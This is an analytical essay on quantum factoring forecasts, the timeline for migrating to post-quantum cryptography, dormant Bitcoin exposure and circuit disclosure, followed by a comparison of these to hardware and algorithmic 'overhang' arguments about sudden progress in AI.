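A much better classical method could break the trend before a quantum computer does. A rumour in late November 2026 suggested that an AI laboratory had found one, but the paper Anthropic released on 30 November concerned lattice-based encryption, which rests on different mathematics from RSA. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the result does not affect RSA. The attack would also need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains.

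### From nothing new to RSA-2048

Gidney estimates the resources his circuit needs for several key lengths. The table compares his figures with the usual estimates for the best classical attack, taken from Tom's Hardware.

| Key length in bits | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates in total | Classical operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 742 | 1.1 billion | 2⁸⁰ |
| 2,048 | 1,399 | 6.5 billion | 2¹¹² |
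| 3,072 | 2,043 | 19 billion | 2¹²⁸ |
| 4,096 | 2,692 | 40 billion | 2¹⁴⁴ |

If the pattern extends to smaller numbers, factoring an 896-bit number would take about 660 logical qubits. A smaller machine running this circuit could factor only what ordinary computers have already factored. Breaking RSA-2048 would take about twice as many logical qubits and eight times as many gates as factoring the 896-bit number.

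Factoring RSA-2048 needs a logical error rate roughly 17 times lower than the first factoring record would, because more qubits have to survive for longer. If the physical error rate is a tenth of the threshold, one or two steps up in code distance would achieve this. Almost all of the engineering would therefore be finished before the machine set that first record. If the number of qubits doubled every year, getting from the first record to RSA-2048 would take a little over a year. At the rate qubit counts grew between Google's Sycamore and Willow chips, it would take about five years.

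Once a machine had broken one RSA-2048 key, its owner could break any other in about five days without further research. The machine would also have enough logical qubits to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, which takes far fewer gates. Longer RSA keys would bring only a short delay. Moving from 2,048 to 4,096 bits multiplies the work for a classical computer by about four billion, but a quantum computer needs only twice as many logical qubits and six times as many gates.

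The jump in the factoring record might also come in stages. Unlike an intercontinental missile, which could not cross the ocean slowly, a quantum computer could start with a smaller advance, such as a first record of 1,024 bits. If it set that record at the start of 2033, it would be only about two years ahead of the old trend of 15 bits a year. If it then reached 1,536 bits in 2034 and 2,048 in 2035, each step would be about 33 years ahead by the same trend. The total gain would be similar, but it would come as two moderate jumps after an unremarkable first result.

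The lasting change would be in the rate of growth, because the length of the numbers a quantum computer can handle grows roughly in proportion to its logical qubits. Grace found a similar link between jumps and growth rates in other trends. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is often a sign that more fast progress will follow.

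### How the measure changes the verdict

The largest number factored is only one way to follow progress, and others give different answers.

| Measure | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Steps needed by the best method for any machine that physics seemed to allow | a jump in 1994 |
| Number of physical qubits and their error rates | gradual improvement |
| Largest number factored | a jump when the machine arrives, possibly in stages |
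| Cost of breaking a 1,024-bit key | little change, or none |
| Cost of breaking a 2,048-bit key | a fall by a factor of billions |

The last two rows depend on the price of a machine that nobody has built. As an illustration, a machine that cost $10 billion to build and run for ten years would break about 730 RSA-2048 keys at five days per key, for about $14 million each. Root.cz reports Lu's estimate that factoring RSA-260 cost the equivalent of $414,000. Scaling that estimate by the sieve formula gives a cost of about $37 quadrillion for an RSA-2048 key on the same hardware, more than two billion times the cost per key on the quantum machine.

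For a 1,024-bit key, the same scaling gives a classical cost of about $32 million. The quantum computer needs about a sixth as many gates as for RSA-2048, so it would cost a little over $2 million per key. Even this advantage might disappear if the attacker had many keys to break, because AI agents at Google DeepMind found a way to share work between keys of the same length. According to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), the method cuts the average cost of each further 1,024-bit key 30-fold compared with earlier techniques, though old keys of this size are now out of use. If the full saving applied here, ordinary computers would break each further key for about $1 million.

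Security can also weaken while the factoring record stays the same, so the largest number factored is an imperfect guide to what an attacker can do. In September 2026, researchers in San Diego and Nancy described a way to forge RSA signatures without factoring anything. For a 1,024-bit key, Xakep reports, the computation took about 1,380 core-years, roughly half the computing time spent factoring RSA-250. The attacker first needs a service that will apply the private key to huge numbers of unpadded inputs, which the most common signature systems do not allow.

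Grace found that measures of a single feature, such as the size of a ship, jump more often than measures of how well a technology does its main job. The 16 product features in her data averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. The factoring record resembles the product features, so it could jump without an equally large jump in the harm that attackers can cause.

### A "singular discontinuity"

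Babbush and colleagues make a stronger claim about that harm, writing that the arrival of cryptographically relevant quantum computers "will represent a singular discontinuity in the history of digital security". Their own analysis shows that much depends on which kind of hardware succeeds first.

Fast-clock quantum computers, such as those with superconducting or photonic qubits, perform basic operations 100 to 1,000 times as fast as slow-clock machines built from neutral atoms or trapped ions. A fast machine could find a Bitcoin user's private key about nine minutes after the public key appeared. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief would have a fair chance of redirecting the payment before it became final. A slow machine could attack only keys that stay exposed for days or longer.

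A fast machine needs relatively few extra qubits to finish quickly. To finish in nine minutes, it has to produce half a million magic states a second, which takes about 25,000 physical qubits in a machine that already has nearly 500,000. If each round of error checks took 100 microseconds instead of one, the same output would require 2.5 million qubits. Babbush and colleagues therefore expect attacks on live payments and on long-exposed keys to become possible at about the same time if the first large enough machine is superconducting. If it uses atoms or ions, attacks on live payments would probably come later than attacks on long-exposed keys, giving users of cryptocurrencies some time to react.

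Even the fast machines would break RSA-2048 keys slowly at first. Gidney's design would break about 73 keys a year, and the 97-day neutral-atom design would break fewer than four. Only a few companies or governments could initially afford such a machine, and most individual keys would not be worth five days of machine time.

The first quantum computer to break a real key could set a record by a wide margin and still have little practical use, as the first transatlantic telegraph cable did in 1858. The cable produced one of the largest jumps in AI Impacts' data, equal to more than 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in the speed of sending a short message. But Grace notes that it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month, and a working replacement took another eight years.

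This comparison has limits, because some keys are far more valuable than others. A software publisher may use one key to sign updates for millions of devices, and anyone who broke that key could sign malicious updates. Breaking 73 such keys a year could do a great deal of damage.

Some attacks need the quantum computer only once. Babbush and colleagues describe cryptocurrency systems whose designers generated public parameters from a secret and then destroyed the secret. One run of Shor's algorithm could recover it, and an ordinary computer could then use it to attack the system repeatedly. Bitcoin doesn't have this weakness, but the privacy service Tornado Cash and part of Ethereum do. Even if quantum computers are slow and have few owners, that would do little to protect these systems, because the first owner could sell or leak the recovered secret.

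Secrecy could make the effect more sudden for the public. A government that broke RSA-2048 would have good reason to hide it, and the public factoring record would stay the same. Google already withholds its best elliptic-curve circuits. People can still follow progress in chips and error rates as long as laboratories report them, but they might learn of the first real break only from its consequences.

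A public test at an intermediate size would give more warning. In October 2026 *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* proposed computing a discrete logarithm modulo a 512-bit prime with an 80-bit exponent. Ordinary computers can already solve this problem, so success would not endanger any properly protected system. But the test would use every component needed to break RSA-2048, some of which are irrelevant to factoring a 128-bit number. Such Diffie-Hellman settings were also in real use. A 2015 scan found that 8.4 per cent of the million most popular web domains still accepted 512-bit groups.

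The test would take 208 logical qubits, or 6,656 cat qubits running for 21 minutes. Breaking RSA-2048 would take about 3.4 times as many cat qubits in the same design. If the number of cat qubits doubled every year, a public success on the test would come nearly two years before a machine large enough to break RSA-2048. If the number grew at the pace from Sycamore to Willow, the gap would be about nine years. The gap could be longer because breaking RSA-2048 also requires far longer bit-flip times than the test.

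The term "singular discontinuity" therefore fits well if a fast machine appears with little public warning while most systems still rely on RSA and elliptic curves. The change would be more gradual if a slow machine came first and its builders published intermediate results. In either case, the damage would depend heavily on how many systems had already moved to post-quantum cryptography.

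## What did thirty years of warning achieve?

By December 2026, most connections from people's browsers to Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the world's web traffic, used encryption designed to resist Shor's algorithm. But the certificates that prove a website's identity still relied on RSA and elliptic curves. Cryptographers had used the wait for hardware to find and test replacements, but few organisations began installing them before 2024.

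### From Shor's discovery to the first standards

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers and is meant to resist quantum attack. Some of it is older than Shor's algorithm. Robert McEliece published an encryption scheme based on error-correcting codes in 1978, and nobody has found a quantum attack that breaks it. But its public keys are hundreds of thousands of bytes long, which made RSA far more convenient.

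Most of the schemes now coming into use grew out of later research on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In 2005 Oded Regev, who later devised the rival factoring algorithm, introduced a problem called learning with errors, in which the task is to recover secret numbers from equations that contain small errors. Suppose the secrets are 2 and 6, and each sum is replaced by its remainder after division by 17. Then 5 × 2 + 3 × 6 leaves 11, but the published equation gives 12, and 7 × 2 + 11 × 6 leaves 12, but the published equation gives 11. If the equations were exact, school algebra would recover the secrets. But the errors grow at each step, and with hundreds of unknowns they hide the answer. Nobody has found an efficient quantum algorithm for this problem.

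Governments were slow to act on this research. In August 2015, 21 years after Shor's discovery, the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that it would move to quantum-resistant algorithms. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called for candidates in December 2016 and accepted 69 for its first round. In August 2024 it published three standards, one that lets two parties establish a shared key (ML-KEM) and two for digital signatures.

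Some of that delay was useful, because a hurried standard could have moved the internet to a scheme weaker than RSA. SIKE, a candidate still under consideration in 2022, relied on a problem that cryptographers had studied for eleven years. That summer, two researchers at KU Leuven broke SIKE in 62 minutes on an ordinary computer, according to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?*

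Other choices are harder to defend. The NSA promoted elliptic curves from 2005, and Bitcoin adopted them at its launch in 2009, although cryptographers had known since the 1990s that Shor's method applied to them. Breaking elliptic-curve keys takes a smaller quantum computer than breaking RSA-2048, so adopting them meant that quantum attacks could become practical sooner.

### Harm before the machine exists

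An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it when a quantum computer becomes available. Upgrading the encryption later does not protect traffic that has already been recorded. *Google's Threat model for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schmieg, Kölbl and Endignoux, 2024) called this threat the main reason organisations were adopting post-quantum schemes.

Nobody has published a reliable measure of how much traffic attackers are storing. The NSA said in October 2026 that attackers were already storing traffic, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO*, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol and US Spending Watchdog Sound the Alarm Over Quantum Threats* mentions only rumours about some governments.

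Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, expressed the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years needed to migrate to new encryption, and z the years until a large enough quantum computer exists. If

x + y > z

then some data will become readable while it still needs to be secret.

Suppose that in December 2026 a hospital is sending records that must stay private for 25 years, and it needs ten years to replace its encryption. If a machine that can break that encryption arrives nine years later, at the end of 2035, then x + y is 35 and z is 9. The hospital would still be sending vulnerable records in 2036, when an eavesdropper could read them at once, though the last of them would need to stay private until 2061.

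Finishing the migration in two years would reduce the sum only to 27. No schedule can satisfy the condition, because x alone is larger than z. Anything an eavesdropper has recorded since the end of 2010 would still be sensitive when the machine arrived. Finishing in 2028 instead of 2036 would still be worthwhile, because it would keep eight years of records out of the eavesdropper's store.

The inequality doesn't account for how long decryption takes. Modern web connections create a fresh key for each session, so an attacker has to break them one at a time. At 18 to 23 minutes per elliptic-curve key, the fast machine in Google's estimate could decrypt about 23,000 to 29,000 sessions a year, a tiny fraction of the world's traffic. Older systems often used one RSA key to protect every session with a server, and breaking that key would expose all the recorded traffic it protected. Europol's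 advice in October 2026 therefore included switching off old protocols as well as preparing for post-quantum cryptography.

### The deadlines in late 2026

A 2022 US security memorandum set 2035 as the goal for migrating federal systems. An executive order of 22 June, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), brought the date forward for the most important systems. In October, NIST published its final roadmap, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), which covers the vulnerable algorithms in general.

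| Date | Who | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Cloudflare | full migration |
| From 2027 | US national security systems | new commercial systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms |
| 2029 | Google | full migration |
| 2030 | European Union | migration of critical infrastructure |
| End of 2030 | US priority federal systems | post-quantum key establishment |
| After 2030 | NIST | vulnerable algorithms deprecated |
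| End of 2031 | US priority federal systems | post-quantum signatures |
| After 2035 | NIST | vulnerable algorithms disallowed |

Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) explains that under NIST's standards, a data owner may keep using a deprecated algorithm after assessing the risk, but may not use a disallowed one. The rules bind federal agencies, and other organisations must comply only if a contract or regulator requires it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre set similar dates in March 2025, asking organisations to migrate their priority systems by 2031 and the rest by 2035.

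In March 2026, Google set 2029 as the date for finishing its own migration. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* attributes the new timeline to progress in hardware, error correction and factoring estimates. Infosecurity Magazine later mistakenly described 2029 as Google's prediction for the machine itself.

Past changes of cryptography took 10 to 20 years from standard to full use, according to NIST. Counting from August 2024, that would be 2034 to 2044, so even the 2035 date assumes a fast transition. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, told FedScoop that the 2031 deadline was "too late. Way too late" (*Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*).

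Gidney doubts there will be a machine by 2030, but he supports NIST's dates because he does not want security to be "contingent on progress being slow". His own 2025 estimate is a good reason for this caution, since nobody could have predicted such a large fall in the requirement by watching hardware. Migrating a year late could also do an organisation more harm than migrating ten years early, because it may lose secrets it can't recover rather than just spend money sooner than necessary.

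The case for waiting is that the new schemes are younger than RSA and that another might fail as SIKE did. Organisations can reduce this risk by using a hybrid, which combines an elliptic-curve key exchange with ML-KEM so that an attacker has to break both. NIST compares this to two padlocks on one door, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026).

Anthropic's lattice result of November 2026 does little to strengthen the case for waiting. According to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026), the attacks would take longer than the life of the galaxy to run. Two days later, Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027, citing research accelerated by AI.

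### Encryption moved faster than signatures

At the start of 2025, 29 per cent of the human web traffic that Cloudflare handled used post-quantum encryption, and by the end of the year more than half did (InfoQ, 2025). In December 2026 the share was 73 per cent of browser connections, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*. The share is lower with bots included. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) gives 57.3 per cent of all requests for July to September 2026, up from 32.0 per cent a year earlier.

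The change was quick because a few companies could make it for everyone else, and most users only had to accept an update. Google turned on hybrid key exchange by default in desktop Chrome in 2024, Apple did the same in its 2025 operating systems, and Cloudflare enabled it for the sites it serves.

These figures cover only the connection between the browser and Cloudflare. Cloudflare often has to fetch the page from the website's own server, called the origin, and only 18 per cent of origin servers support post-quantum key exchange. A page that reaches the browser under the new encryption may therefore have travelled from the origin to Cloudflare under the old encryption, and an eavesdropper could record it there.

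Signatures have lagged partly because the danger to them comes later. An attacker who forges a login signature ten years after the login gains nothing, so x in Mosca's inequality is usually zero, and migration only has to finish before the machine arrives.

The other obstacle is the size of the new signatures and keys. Regenscheid (2026), in a presentation for NIST, gives 2,420 bytes for a signature in the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of the new standards, compared with 384 bytes for RSA-3072 and 64 for an elliptic-curve signature. Regenscheid warns of difficulties where bandwidth is scarce, as in satellite navigation and messages between vehicles. Opening a web connection involves several signatures and keys, and the new schemes would raise their total size to about 15 kilobytes.

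Cloudflare plans to avoid most of this with Merkle tree certificates. An authority arranges a large batch of certificates in a tree of hashes, which are short digital fingerprints, and signs only the top. Each website then sends the hashes that connect its certificate to the top. For a million certificates, that takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A browser that already holds the signed top does not need a separate post-quantum signature for each certificate.

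Google now gives priority to migrating signatures, although Security Boulevard's *Google Aggressively Targets 2029 to Migrate Fully to PQC* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the threat to signatures lies in the future, while the threat to stored traffic is already present. Cloudflare infers from this priority that Google is worried about a capable quantum computer arriving as early as 2030. A simpler explanation is that the migration of encryption is already well advanced and signatures will take longer.

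The risk of forged software updates will last longest for devices that cannot replace their signature-checking code. Such a device, if sold in 2026 and used for 15 years, will depend on the old signatures until 2041.

### What US agencies did with the time

In December 2023 an adviser to the US government's chief information security officer said that civilian agencies had "a comprehensive inventory" of the vulnerable cryptography in their critical systems. He admitted that the first attempt was imperfect (FedScoop, *Federal agencies take ‘most important’ first step with inventorying cryptography*).

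The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found much less. It examined 24 agencies between February 2024 and September 2025 and published the results in October 2026. One agency had a fully adequate inventory, 22 had incomplete ones and one had none. Eighteen said they lacked expertise in cryptography, and none had tested post-quantum schemes in its own systems, according to MeriTalk's *GAO*. The audit ended before the 2026 executive order, so some agencies may have improved since.

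Money is part of the explanation. The government estimated that migrating priority systems would cost about $7.1 billion, much of it to replace old equipment, but agencies received no new funding for the inventory, a NIST engineer said in FedTech's *Agencies Question Security Protocols Amid Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable gave another reason at a congressional briefing in November. Policymakers often pay for security after an incident, he said, and "if we do that in this case, we lose", according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*.

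He suggested the preparations for the year 2000 computer bug as a model. But everyone knew the date of that problem, and a failure to prepare would have been visible the next morning. The arrival of a quantum computer has no fixed date, and a government that had one might keep it secret, so an agency can put off the work for years without visible consequences.

### Bitcoin that nobody can move

Most Bitcoin addresses contain only a hash of the public key, so the key stays hidden until the owner spends the coins. But in Bitcoin's first years, many payments put the key itself on the public ledger. Babbush and colleagues count more than 1.7 million bitcoin secured by these exposed keys, about 8 per cent of all the bitcoin that can ever exist. Including other types of address, they estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoin are both dormant and vulnerable.

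An owner can protect these coins only by signing a transaction that moves them, which is impossible if the private key is lost. Better cryptography for new transactions would not protect coins that cannot be moved, and because their public keys are permanently exposed, an attacker with even a slow quantum computer could take them.

A thief would still need time to break the exposed keys. Miners in the early years earned 50 bitcoin per block, and if every exposed key held that amount, there would be 34,000 keys. Google's fast machine would take 14 to 18 months to break them all, though the first theft would probably affect the price of bitcoin.

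Bitcoin's users could leave the coins to whoever breaks the keys first, limit how fast anyone can spend them, or "burn" them by changing the rules so that nobody can. Burning would also destroy the property of any owner who still has a key but has not moved the coins. Babbush and colleagues want governments to recommend burning and, as a fallback, to legalise "digital salvage", a regulated recovery of abandoned coins similar to the recovery of sunken treasure. They argue that without a legal route, criminals or hostile states would probably take the coins.

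### Publishing the estimate without the circuits

Google released a zero-knowledge proof instead of its elliptic-curve circuits. Such a proof lets others verify a claim without learning the secret behind it. A program tested each circuit on inputs derived from a hash of the circuit, so the researchers could not pick inputs on which a faulty circuit happened to work. Anyone can use the proof to check that each circuit passed and stayed within the stated limits. The proof does not cover the estimate of 500,000 physical qubits, which depends on assumptions about hardware.

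Babbush and colleagues compare this to responsible disclosure in computer security, where researchers keep the details of a flaw private until the system's owner has had time to fix it. Replacing cryptography takes years, so they think it is now prudent to stop publishing improved attacks. They also want trustworthy estimates to remain public, because defenders need to know how close the threat is and an unfounded claim could itself damage confidence in a currency.

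The argument against secrecy is that the circuits are useless without a quantum computer, and anyone able to build one could probably design good circuits too. Secrecy also stops other researchers from finding mistakes or improvements that would show the threat to be closer. Here, secrecy caused little delay, since another group published circuits of about the same size in June.

Withholding the circuits did little harm either, because the numbers were public and others could verify them. Cloudflare says that Oratomic, the company behind the neutral-atom design, also deliberately left out crucial details. If laboratories stop publishing the numbers too, organisations will have less warning of how far the requirement has fallen, which would strengthen Gidney's argument for early deadlines.

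### Who would still be exposed in 2032

Suppose a machine that can break elliptic-curve keys arrives at the start of 2032. It would still set a record far ahead of the old trend, but preparation would have reduced the damage. If every organisation in the table had met its deadlines, Google, Cloudflare and the most important US federal systems would no longer depend on the broken schemes. For most people with an up-to-date browser, the main loss would be the secrecy of old traffic that someone had thought worth storing and decrypting.

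Less important federal systems could still be using RSA under NIST's rules, which allow it until the end of 2035. So could any company outside those rules that had postponed migrating. For these organisations, the change would be nearly as abrupt as if nobody had warned them, but they could at least hurry to migrate. A patient whose records an eavesdropper captured in 2020 could do nothing, and the owner of a device that cannot accept new signatures could only replace it.

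## Which kind of overhang is this, and when does an overhang cause a jump?

Shor's algorithm is waiting for hardware. People who forecast AI have mostly worried about the opposite, a hardware overhang, where the hardware exists and only the idea is missing. Some writers call both overhangs, but they lead to quite different expectations about how sudden the change will be when the missing part arrives.

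### Spare hardware and missing hardware

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined a forecast by several AI researchers that cheap processors would match the human brain within a few decades, that human-level software would follow within two more decades, and that human-level AI would therefore exist before 2060. The weak point was the step from hardware to software. According to Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. Perhaps AI depended on rare insights that would not come faster with more researchers. Sandberg wrote that ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot beat a thousand working for ten.

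Sandberg expected an early breakthrough in AI to be gradual and a late one to be sharp. He reasoned that if hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will run on the largest computer its makers can afford, with little capacity left for more copies. If software is the limit, hardware will keep improving past the level needed, and whoever finds the software can immediately run many copies or much faster ones. Sandberg called this spare capacity a hardware overhang.

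*Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) keeps the same idea under the term "computing overhang" and adds that copies of the AI might soon outnumber people. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* also describes the alternative, in which the software comes before cheap hardware, so the first powerful AI is expensive and remains rare. Shor's algorithm fits this second case.

These terms have since become muddled. The forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that researchers use "compute overhang" in several ways, and suggests that the best candidate for a standard meaning is how quickly laboratories could scale up their largest training runs. "Algorithmic overhang" is more confusing because people use it for opposite situations. *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2* argues that the world has enough data and chips for superintelligence and lacks only a theory of how brains learn. It gives better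 than even odds that, once someone finds that theory, a start-up could build the machine from off-the-shelf parts. That situation is a hardware overhang, but others take "algorithmic overhang" to mean a surplus of algorithms, which would describe Shor's algorithm.

### A model with two quantities

Let H be the amount of hardware one user can get, and R the amount that one copy of a program needs. The user can then run H/R copies at once. Before anyone knows the algorithm, no amount of hardware is enough.

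In the table, hardware doubles every two years, so ten doublings, a factor of 1,024, take 20 years. One column starts with about a thousand times more hardware than the program needs, and the next with about a thousand times less. The last column also starts with too little, but in year 14 someone finds a way to run the program on a thousandth of the hardware.

| Years since the algorithm | Spare hardware | Missing hardware | Missing hardware, then a late saving |
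|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 copies | none | none |
| 12 | about 66,000 | none | none |
| 14 | about 131,000 | none | 128 copies |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 copy | 1,024 |
| 22 | about 2 million | 2 | 2,048 |
| 40 | about 1 billion | 1,024 | about 1 million |

With spare hardware, the first user can run a thousand copies on the day of the discovery. If the hardware is missing, it takes 20 years before anyone can run one copy and another 20 before anyone can run a thousand.

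The step from no copies to one can still be a jump, but only if the program is useless below a certain size. A weather model can run on a smaller computer with a coarser grid and still give a forecast, so its value grows smoothly with the size of the computer. A quantum computer with half the logical qubits needed for RSA-2048 can factor a number about half as long, but that reveals nothing about the 2,048-bit key, so there is a threshold below which the computer is useless for breaking that key.

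The spare-hardware column depends on the assumption that nothing did the job before. Suppose an older program did the same work but needed R_old units of hardware per copy, while the new one needs R_new. The improvement at the moment of discovery is

(H / R_new) ÷ (H / R_old) = R_old / R_new

and H has cancelled out. If the new program needs half as much hardware as the old one, output doubles, whether the user owns one computer or a million. AI Impacts makes the same point with audio players. Anyone can copy a new one onto millions of machines overnight, but on each it replaces a player that was slightly worse. In their view, copying may amplify a discontinuity that already exists, but it is hard to see how it could create one.

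Participants in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, objected to his case for a fast transition on the grounds that if hardware is cheap and useful, the developers of slightly less capable AI should already have been using it. One participant replied that the right algorithm might be so unlike its predecessors that it does not work at all until it suddenly does, but admitted that this discontinuity would then need an explanation that doesn't rely on spare hardware. Shor's algorithm shows that such a break is possible. The best older method needs about 2¹¹² operations to break RSA-2048, so the new method has no practical predecessor.

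### When a late saving meets an existing machine

The recent history of quantum factoring resembles the last column of the table more than the middle one, because the hardware requirement has kept falling during the wait. LessWrong's *Computing overhang* defines an overhang broadly enough to include this case, as a situation in which new algorithms use existing computers far more efficiently than before.

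If a company had already built a grid of five million good qubits when the best estimate for breaking RSA-2048 was still 20 million, its engineers would have expected to wait for two more doublings. A circuit like Gidney's, which needs about 900,000 qubits, would have let their machine break RSA-2048 on the day he published it, with enough qubits to run five copies. In fact, the largest relevant chips had about a hundred qubits when Gidney published his reduction, so it brought the date of a working attack closer without causing a jump.

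The surprise could be larger on some hardware than on others. Gidney's superconducting-grid machine uses about 640 physical qubits per logical qubit, while the smallest neutral-atom design uses about eight. Bringing the grid down to eight would cut the requirement 80-fold, or more than six doublings. Nobody knows whether a flat chip, with its short links, allows this. Neutral-atom designs already use the efficient codes, so by Cain and colleagues' estimate, better codes would bring the date for those machines forward by only one doubling.

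A late reduction in the hardware an algorithm needs can also cause a jump only if someone has already built the machine for another purpose. Ordinary computers have many uses, so there are usually plenty available to run a new program, but nobody had idle qubits for Shor's algorithm in 1994. If companies build large quantum computers to simulate molecules before anyone can break RSA-2048, those machines could become spare hardware for factoring.

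### Which kind gives more warning

People get almost no warning before someone finds a missing insight. Shor told nobody what he was attempting. Sandberg worried that the final insight in AI would come after decades of disappointment, when most people had stopped preparing and hardware was most plentiful.

A hardware shortfall is easier to watch because laboratories publish the size and error rates of their chips. But those figures track H, and most of the narrowing since 2019 has come from falls in R, which nobody could have predicted from a chip roadmap. When an algorithm is waiting for hardware, people can therefore see that a jump may come, but it is much harder to tell when.

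The missing part also affects who gets the technology first. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) expects algorithmic breakthroughs to be "more lumpy, stochastic, and local" than access to computing power. A small group is more likely to make a decisive discovery than to acquire most of the world's computers. If hardware is plentiful and researchers share their work openly, he argues, a small group might find the last missing idea and gain enormous power. Shor's algorithm is public, so the advantage will go to whoever can afford a quantum computer capable of running it, probably a large company or a government.

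### Three arguments about AGI

AI Impacts examined several reasons to expect a sudden jump around artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Three resemble the story of Shor's algorithm.

The one-algorithm argument is that intelligence might be conceptually simple, so researchers could discover it in a few steps or even one. Because intelligence is very valuable, each step would bring huge progress on some measure. AI Impacts supports the simplicity premise by noting that evolution found intelligence relatively quickly, and that present deep learning may already be the algorithm and need only more hardware and adjustment. In that case, researchers would mainly be waiting for computing power, which people would traditionally expect to bring gradual progress.

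They reply that people have invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare. They would change their minds if someone gave strong reasons to think intelligence is unusually simple, and if simple inventions turned out to cause jumps more often than their data suggests. Shor's algorithm gives some support to the premise that a single simple idea can matter enormously, but it also shows that a large advance in theory can take decades to have a practical effect.

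According to the starting-high argument, the first example of a new kind of technology trivially takes some count from zero to one, but it might also start high on a measure that people care about. The first aeroplane was already 40 feet wide, although nobody was trying to build wide flying machines. AGI, on this argument, would be unusually new and might start high on measures that matter. AI Impacts replies that if a new ability were important, people would already have been pursuing the same end by other means, and some broader measure of their progress would jump as well. For example, an AI that suddenly transformed the economy would cause a jump in people's ability to turn resources into profit. Since jumps in such broad measures are rare, important technologies probably seldom start high. The group invites counterexamples to the link between the new measure and the broader one.

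Quantum factoring supports AI Impacts' reasoning that when a very important measure jumps, a broader, older one jumps too. They had invited others to find counterexamples. Gidney's machine would raise the number of RSA-2048 keys broken per year from zero to about 73, but it would also cause a jump in the broader, older measure, the largest number factored. The case fits less well with their belief that no technology is likely to start high on any interesting measure, though builders could make the start less abrupt by first running a smaller machine on 1,024-bit keys.

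A broader measure would be how hard it is to learn someone's secrets by any means, including bribery, burglary and malicious software. Spies who can already steal a key from a poorly protected computer would gain much less from a quantum computer. By that measure, there might be no jump for many targets, and quantum factoring might be the counterexample after all. Whether it counts depends on whether breaking a key matters in itself or only as a way to learn secrets. No machine has broken such a key, so it is at most a predicted counterexample.

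The payoff-threshold argument is that technology improves smoothly but its value may not. Boats can improve gradually for centuries before one reaches the next island. AI Impacts responds with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times more to reach that speed. The record for bullet speed would leap, but buyers would pay so much for the new gun that its value for money would barely change. The group describes its response as a theoretical argument with uncertain support. Nuclear weapons are consistent with it, since they were a leap in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

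This reply is partly right for factoring. At the earlier illustrative cost of $14 million per key, a thief who values a key at $15 million gains only $1 million. But buyers can bring a threshold closer only if money can remove the remaining obstacles. In April 1994 it could not, because nobody had worked out how to correct errors in a quantum computer. The reply also covers only the buyer's gain. The owner of the key loses just as much when the theft is expensive, so the harm can still jump even if the thief's profit does not.

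### A stricter test for a sudden algorithm

To serve as a precedent for a sudden leap in AI, an algorithm should put a problem in a better complexity class, so that the work grows more slowly as inputs get longer, and should also be about a hundred times faster than earlier methods on the cases people were already solving. Strassen's method for multiplying matrices meets only the first condition. The number of operations it needs grows as roughly the 2.81th power of the matrix size instead of the cube, but it is only modestly faster at ordinary sizes.

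Shor's algorithm easily passes the first half if we allow a change of machine, since it replaces sub-exponential growth in running time with polynomial growth. It fails the second half because, with no machine to run on, it did not speed up any factoring that people were already doing.

Even a future quantum computer might not factor the 512-bit keys that were common in 1994 any faster than classical computers do now. Scaling down from the 2020 factoring record gives an estimate of about 640 core-hours for a 512-bit number, or under 40 minutes on a thousand processor cores. Extending Gidney's gate counts to the same size gives roughly three and a half hours on his million-qubit machine. The quantum computer would be far faster on RSA-2048, but nobody was factoring numbers that large before. Cryptographers choose key lengths to put typical keys beyond the reach of known methods, so a new factoring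 method can be revolutionary without speeding up much existing work.

The classical factoring methods developed after 1977 made Rivest's 125-digit problem vastly easier and could run on machines that already existed. This was closer to a hardware overhang than Shor's case was, though the gains came in stages over more than a decade.

### What a pause in AI might store up

The main overhang argument against a pause in AI development is that chips would keep improving during the pause, and laboratories might use all the added computing power at once when it ended. That would leave safety researchers and the public less time to adapt to each new level of ability. For example, if governments banned all progress in AI capabilities for five years and the computing power available for a training run doubled every year, it would be 32 times larger when the ban ended.

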